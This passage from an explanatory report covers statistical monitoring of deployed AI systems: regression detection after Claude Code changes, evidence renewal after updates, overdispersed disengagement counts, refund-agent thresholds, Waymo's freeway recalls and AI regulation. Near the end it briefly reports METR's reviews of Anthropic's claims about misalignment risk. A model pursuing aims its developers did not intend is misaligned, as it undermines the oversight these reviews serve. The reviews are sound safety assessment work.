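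Internal tests failed to prevent the problems, for a different reason in each case. Tests of the lower reasoning setting had shown slightly worse results and much faster replies, and the company accepted the trade-off. The bug that deleted reasoning went undetected in code reviews, automated tests and staff use. Two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment that ran only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause once they started looking.

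Several weeks of testing had shown no decline from the system prompt's instruction to write shorter replies. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

A drop that small is hard to detect. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores, so suppose that an agent's success rate falls from 60% to 57%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs:

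n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200 trials

With 500 trials per version, the chance of detecting the drop would be only about 16%. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of trials needed. If their results differed on 15% of tasks, about 1,300 tasks would be enough. Repeated runs of one task have correlated results, so they add less information than runs of new tasks.

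Running more evaluations also creates more chances for a false result. If a company compares two equally good prompts on 20 independent evaluations, it has about a 40% chance of seeing a significant drop on at least one. A 3% drop on one evaluation could therefore be luck, but Anthropic saw the drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Users can also look for changes in how an agent works, which doesn't require knowing whether its answers are right. In an audit described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. This shift fits the causes Anthropic found, although the company's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit.

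Anthropic now plans to introduce more changes gradually. A gradual release makes measurement easier if the company chooses at random who gets the new version. Both groups then send similar requests in the same week, and the same grader marks the results, so any difference between the groups' results must come from the version or from chance.

### The 56.5-hour fault of August 2025

A fault with a known start and end is much easier to analyse. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a status notice from Anthropic, which reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests from 17:30 UTC on 25 August 2025 to 02:00 on 28 August. Anthropic blamed an update to the software that runs the model, and reversed the update. Anyone with a log of Opus 4.1's work could compare those 56.5 hours with the days before and after, and would know which change to blame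 for any difference.

Anthropic later described three overlapping faults that summer, a more complicated case than the notice suggested. The same faulty configuration affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September and made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The routing fault that had begun on 5 August also affected Sonnet 4. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change to traffic balancing. A dated record of every change would have let them check this quickly.

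The routing fault also affected some users much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, although the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected was 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour. A sample of requests from just a few users could easily have missed the fault or greatly overstated how common it was.

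### When old evidence counts for a new version

After an update, the shop has to decide whether the tasks it checked on the old version still count as evidence about the new one. Pan and colleagues hold that a change can invalidate earlier evidence, and they would treat every update as a repair, including the changes that a self-improving system makes to itself.

The strongest reason to restart the count is that nobody can reliably predict what a change will affect. The line in Claude Code's prompt was meant to shorten replies, but it made the code worse. Small risks also add up. If the shop updates its agent every week and is 99% confident each time that the new version is no worse, the chance that all 52 updates in a year were harmless is 59%, assuming the risks are independent.

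A team that restarts its audit count after every update may never learn much about its rate of severe failures. With monthly updates and 10,000 audits a month, finding no severe failures would still not support an upper bound below 300 per million.

Salako and Muhammad cite conservative Bayesian methods that give a new version some credit for its predecessor's safe operation. One assumes that the change was an improvement, and another relies on prior confidence that the software has no faults. The value of the old record depends on how well the assessor can defend these assumptions. In the earlier driverless-car example, 99% confidence that the new version was no worse greatly shortened its test, but 80% confidence made the test longer than it would have been without the old record.

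The shop can test part of this belief by running both versions on the same tasks. *RADE* (2026) proposes recording the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. The shop can then inspect those requests, since the new version may be right where the old one was wrong, or the reverse. The measure doesn't detect changes within an outcome, so the shop would also have to compare the amount paid and the account that received it.

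A new version can fail on a task where the old one succeeded only if the two acted differently. This gives an upper limit:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of tasks where the new version acts differently and fails

Suppose the versions act differently on 2% of 300,000 replayed tasks. Employees need to check only those 6,000 tasks, which takes 200 hours instead of 10,000. If none is a severe failure, the update adds at most 10 severe failures per million, by the rule of three. Adding the old version's upper bound of 10 per million gives a total of 20 per million, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. To lower the total to 10, the shop would need twice as many tasks for each bound.

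This works well for payments, which a program can compare exactly. It doesn't work for the wording of replies, which differs almost every time.

The shop can keep a fixed set of test cases that includes past failures, whatever it decides about old evidence. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running such a set automatically whenever the model, the prompt, the search method or the main documents change. *RADE* adds a fresh set of cases each time, because a fixed set can't reveal new kinds of failure.

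### Overdispersion and the California disengagement reports

The control chart was based on the assumption that failures are independent. If they come in clusters, as with the misrouted requests, the counts are overdispersed and the chart gives more false alarms. Suppose the variance of the refund agent's daily failures is 66 instead of 33. With the limit still at 50, the chart would give a false alarm roughly every six weeks instead of every 15 months.

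Pan and colleagues correct for overdispersion in their analysis of two years of disengagement reports from four driverless-car companies in California. For each company m and month t, they assume that the number of disengagements N follows a Poisson distribution with this average:

average of N = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

Here α sets the company's starting rate, and β measures how the rate changes. If β is negative, disengagements per mile are falling. A β of −0.072, for example, means each month's rate is e^(−0.072), or 93%, of the previous month's.

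They then measure the overdispersion of each company's counts:

φ = [sum of (actual count − predicted count)² / predicted count] / (number of months − number of fitted parameters)

If the Poisson assumption is right, φ is about 1. If φ is larger, the ordinary standard error of β is too small, and multiplying by √φ corrects it. Statisticians call this a quasi-Poisson model. The last column of the table gives a 95% interval for the monthly change, calculated from β and its corrected standard error.

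| Company | Disengagements | φ | β | Corrected standard error | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

The intervals for Cruise and Pony AI lie entirely below zero, so their rates fell by more than chance can easily explain. A decline of 7% a month would have cut Cruise's rate by about 80% over the two years. Pony AI's counts were the most overdispersed, but its decline was steep enough to remain clear after the correction.

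Waymo's interval includes zero. Its decline is well short of significance with the correction and would be just short without it, when the standard error would be 0.011. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right decision for Waymo is to keep monitoring rather than report progress. Waymo may still have improved, since its interval over two years is compatible with anything from a 70% fall to a rise of about 25%. It already had the lowest rate of the four.

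The correction widens the intervals but doesn't explain why the counts vary so much. Pan and colleagues mention clusters of bad months and changes in the fleet and the mix of routes. Monthly totals also hide differences between individual cars.

Even a clear decline in disengagements doesn't prove that the cars became safer, because a disengagement depends partly on the driver. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have coped, which raises the count, and a danger the driver misses isn't counted at all. If drivers came to trust the cars more, or a company moved its tests to easier streets, the rate would fall without any improvement in the software. Crashes are rarer and more serious than disengagements, and Pan and colleagues warn against adding the two together without a model of severity. Evidence about crashes has to come from crash records, such as those Waymo publishes for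 its driverless service.

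## Using measured rates to accept, restrict or withdraw a system

Employees at the refund shop have audited 400,000 of the agent's tasks and found two severe failures. The estimated rate is 5 per million, half the target of 10. But the Poisson limit for two failures is 6.30, so the 95% upper bound is 6.30/400,000, or about 15.7 per million, which is above the target. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the agent meets its safety requirement.

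The shop should have expected an unclear result. An agent with a true rate of 5 severe failures per million tasks has an 86% chance of at least one in 400,000 tasks, and even one puts the upper bound on the rate at 11.9 per million.

### Fixing the responses in advance

The shop can decide before an audit what it will do for each possible result, and who may order it.

| Measured value | Threshold | Response | Who can order it |
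|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast failure rate of a new version | More than 1.5 times the current rate | Delay the release and investigate | Any engineer on the release |
| Upper bound on severe failures | At most 10 per million | Release, or wider use | Head of operations |
| Upper bound on severe failures | Above 10 per million, with the estimate at 10 or below | More review, or narrower operating conditions | Operations manager |
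| Estimate of severe failures | Above 10 per million | Return to the previous version | Engineer on duty |
| Sequential test after an update | Alarm | Return to the previous version | Engineer on duty |
| Mass payout, attempted or real | One | Withdraw the agent until someone finds the cause | Any employee |

In an audit of 400,000 tasks, five severe failures put the estimated rate above the limit of 10 per million. The shop would need nine to show with 95% confidence that the agent is over the limit. It acts at five because a delay could hurt customers, and because an agent with a true rate of 5 per million would have five or more failures in such an audit only about 5% of the time.

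Returning to the previous version is safe only if that version still fits current conditions. If the shop has since shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14, the previous version may still apply the 30-day period.

Thresholds should be fixed early, mainly because people can almost always find a way to pass a system they want to release. At 75% confidence instead of 95%, the upper bound for two failures in 400,000 tasks is 9.8 per million, so the refund agent would pass. A manager who proposed 75% after seeing the result might sincerely think it reasonable, but an agent whose true failure rate was exactly at the limit would pass a test at that confidence level about a quarter of the time.

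Sometimes a threshold has to change, for instance because it was set on the wrong measure. The shop should then record the date and reason for the change, and report the next results against both the old and new thresholds.

Rao and colleagues list who should monitor a system, and how often, as open questions in the field. One sensible arrangement is to let many people stop a system quickly but only a few restart it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a similar division at Waymo. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the next day. A separate Safety Board first reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. The delay did little harm because the restriction was already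 in force.

### Three ways to bring the refund agent within its limit

The shop can audit more tasks, strengthen its review, or take the riskiest tasks away from the agent. The estimates below assume that an audit or a review takes two minutes, that stronger review means 30,000 more reviews a month, and that an employee needs four minutes to handle an order from start to finish.

| Choice | Work | What has to be true |
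|---|---|---|
| Audit 230,000 more tasks, for a total of 630,000 | 7,700 hours for this version | None of them is a severe failure |
| Raise the share that review stops from 90% to 94% | 1,000 hours a month | The extra reviews catch failures that now escape |
| Give the 50,000 foreign-currency orders to employees | 3,300 hours a month | The failures are concentrated there, and employees make fewer |

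If the agent's true rate is 5 severe failures per million tasks, it has only a 32% chance of completing another 230,000 tasks without one, so the shop would probably spend 7,700 more hours on auditing and still not have proof that the agent meets the limit. Extending the audit after seeing the result would also give an agent exactly at the limit another chance to pass.

More review can keep the system within its limit of one harmful failure a month without changing the agent. If the agent makes 15.7 severe failures in a month's million tasks, at most one (6.4%) may get past review, so review must stop about 94% of them. The system then relies more on review to prevent harm.

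That calculation treats the 94% as known exactly, but the shop has to measure it. For 95% confidence in the whole claim, it needs 97.5% confidence in each of the two parts, the agent's rate of severe failures and the share of them that review stops. The bound on the agent's rate then rises to 18 per million, and review must stop 94.5% of severe failures. If the shop tests this by planting 1,000 severe failures among the ordinary tasks, employees can miss only about 40, so they have to catch about 96%. The planted cases must go through the whole process, including the step that selects cases for review, and must include the kinds that reviewers tend to miss, such as those involving two customers with the same name.

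Another way to restrict the agent is to give it fewer kinds of task. Suppose both failures were on foreign-currency orders, which make up 5% of its work. The other 380,000 audited tasks then contain no severe failures, so the upper bound on their severe failure rate is 7.9 per million. If the agent handles 950,000 such tasks a month and 90% of failures are stopped, at most 0.75 severe failures a month should reach customers.

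This reasoning is only valid if the shop suspected foreign-currency orders before the audit. After any two failures, someone can find a group that contains both. If the shop divided its orders into 20 equal groups, two unrelated failures would fall into the same group 5% of the time, and dividing the orders in other ways, such as by currency, product, country or hour of the day, would give more chances of a match. The chance that both would fall into a single group named in advance is only 0.25%.

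Employees make severe mistakes too. If the limit covers all refunds, the agent's 0.75 harmful failures a month leave 0.25 a month for the 50,000 orders that employees now handle, or 5 per million orders. The shop would have to audit the employees' work as well.

The shop had suspected the foreign-currency orders since it first planned its sampling, so it assigns them to employees at once. Meanwhile, it adds the extra reviews and plants the 1,000 failures. If employees miss no more than 40 of those failures, the agent can handle foreign-currency orders again. The restriction would take about 10,000 hours over 90 days, compared with 3,000 for the stronger review, so it makes sense as a temporary measure. The shop drops the longer audit because it would probably fail and its result would apply only to the current version.

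### Safety performance indicators

The shop's decision depends on several assumptions that could stop being true. For example, the bound of 15.7 per million assumes that 5% of orders are in foreign currencies. Both failures came from those orders, so if their share doubled, the estimated rate of severe failures would double.

Engineers record such assumptions in a safety argument. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that link the evidence to the claims. They also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not be supported. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a severe failure that review should have stopped. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as planted failures that were too easy to spot.

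A safety performance indicator (SPI) tests one of these claims while the system is in use. The term comes from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. If an SPI's value goes beyond its threshold, the claim no longer has support, even if nobody has been hurt.

| Claim in the safety argument | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Review stops enough severe failures | Misses among 50 planted failures a month | 6 or more |
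| Foreign-currency orders are at most 5% of tasks | Their share each week | Above 5% |
| The payment system blocks charges to customers' cards | Test charges sent every night | Any that goes through |
| The shop notices a fault within 24 hours | Time to detect a staged fault | More than 24 hours |

The thresholds have to allow for chance. If employees catch 96% of planted failures, they will miss six or more of the 50 planted in a month, and so trigger an alarm, about once in six years. If their catch rate falls to 80%, there is a 95% chance of an alarm in the first month. If it falls only to 90%, the chance is 38% each month.

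Indicators like these give earlier warning than counts of harm. With one harmful failure a month, the shop might need half a year to notice that its review had got worse. Checking 50 planted cases a month takes reviewers less than two hours in total.

### When evidence expires

A change to a system can invalidate old evidence, so Pan and colleagues recommend a written reliability case that lists the events that require new evidence. These include changes to the model, its tools or the documents it searches.

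The refund shop also sets a 90-day limit because it may miss some changes. The model's supplier may update it without notice, and customers may change gradually. A breached SPI is a third trigger. After any of the three, the agent should automatically fall back to narrower conditions or fuller review unless someone renews the evidence. If the shop only sends a reminder, a busy team can leave the agent running on an expired audit.

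Renewal takes a lot of work when failures are rare. Auditing 300,000 tasks every 90 days would be full-time work for about 20 employees, even if they never found a severe failure. This is a reason to prefer safeguards that the shop can test with little work, such as a block on card charges.

Evidence can also support a conclusion for a reason that will soon stop applying. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published their assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October 2026. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the claim was right, but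 mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. A more capable model would therefore weaken the main support for the claim, even with the same safeguards and training.

METR's review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking it.

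A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating such research among the changes since its previous edition. Readers can judge such a result only if they know which threshold applied when the company measured it.

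### Waymo's freeway restriction in November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

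Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, but that figure could not settle the question because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes. Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents led to a collision or an injury. Cars could have driven into construction zones every day without changing the published result, as long as they did not hit anyone.

Even where the average applies, it hides differences between cities. The overall reduction in crashes in the IIHS study combines reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

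The freeway problem had already led to one recall.

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones | Freeway restrictions until Waymo changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restrictions the next day, then a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
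| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed new software | Freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven closed-lane incidents | California's ban, a nationwide pause and a new recall |

The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The later incidents are strong evidence that this was not enough. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV cited the fact that these incidents came after the earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

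These counts don't show whether the June software reduced the failure rate, because Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars encountered. The rate should be measured per closure encountered, not per mile, since a car can't enter a closed lane on a mile of freeway that has none. To show with 95% confidence that cars enter at most one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. It would need more if several cars met the same closure, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake. Five of the April incidents happened on one day, and all seven May incidents happened on a single day that month.

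Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covers closed freeway lanes and has no permanent remedy yet. The other covers intersections where a police officer directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. For now, Waymo is addressing the closed-lane problem by keeping the cars off freeways.

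Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions before. When its cars had trouble with flooded roads in the spring, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a repair, according to a letter from NHTSA.

Waymo's handling of school buses is another reason to test a repair in the conditions that caused the failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

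A ban can also make people less safe. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, some passengers now face more danger because they travel in human-driven cars instead. The published data aren't enough to tell whether Waymo's cars are safer there. But the restriction applies only to the condition in doubt, and Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on other streets. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective, but KQED mentions no number of closures that the cars must pass correctly.

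### What the law requires

Laws on deployed AI mostly require companies to set their own thresholds, write a plan and report serious harm quickly. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI medical devices under rules that mostly also apply to other devices.

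| Rule | What the company must do | Number or plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance | Numbers that the provider chooses |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and declare its accuracy in the instructions | A declared number, but no general minimum |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance after release | A plan |
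| AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Deadlines: 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US medical device reporting, 21 CFR Part 803 | Report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if they recurred | Deadlines: 30 days, or 5 working days when urgent action is needed |
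| FDA predetermined change control plan (optional) | Describe future changes to the device and how to test them | A plan with pass marks that the manufacturer proposes and the FDA reviews |

The reporting duties don't depend on a failure rate. A diagnostic system that meets its declared accuracy must still be reported if one of its mistakes leads to a patient's death. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

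Under the original Act, most duties on high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider therefore has to check for amendments to the 2024 text to know which date applies.

A change control plan lets a manufacturer update an AI device without a new application if the update stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests. Of these rules, it is the most similar to the refund shop's table of responses. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommended that manufacturers describe how they would monitor a device's performance in use. Rao and colleagues cite a White House memorandum, M-25-21, that requires federal agencies to continuously monitor the AI they use.

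Road regulators do not work from a permitted failure rate either. American law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and what counts as unreasonable is a matter of judgement. California has set the order of its responses but not how many violations trigger each one. Under rules in force since 1 July 2026, police can issue notices of noncompliance when driverless cars break traffic laws. Repeated or severe violations can lead to gradually stronger penalties, up to the loss of the company's permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

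The AI Act doesn't list retail refunds among its high-risk uses, so the refund agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act. The shop therefore chooses both the limit of one harmful failure a month and the 95% confidence level itself.
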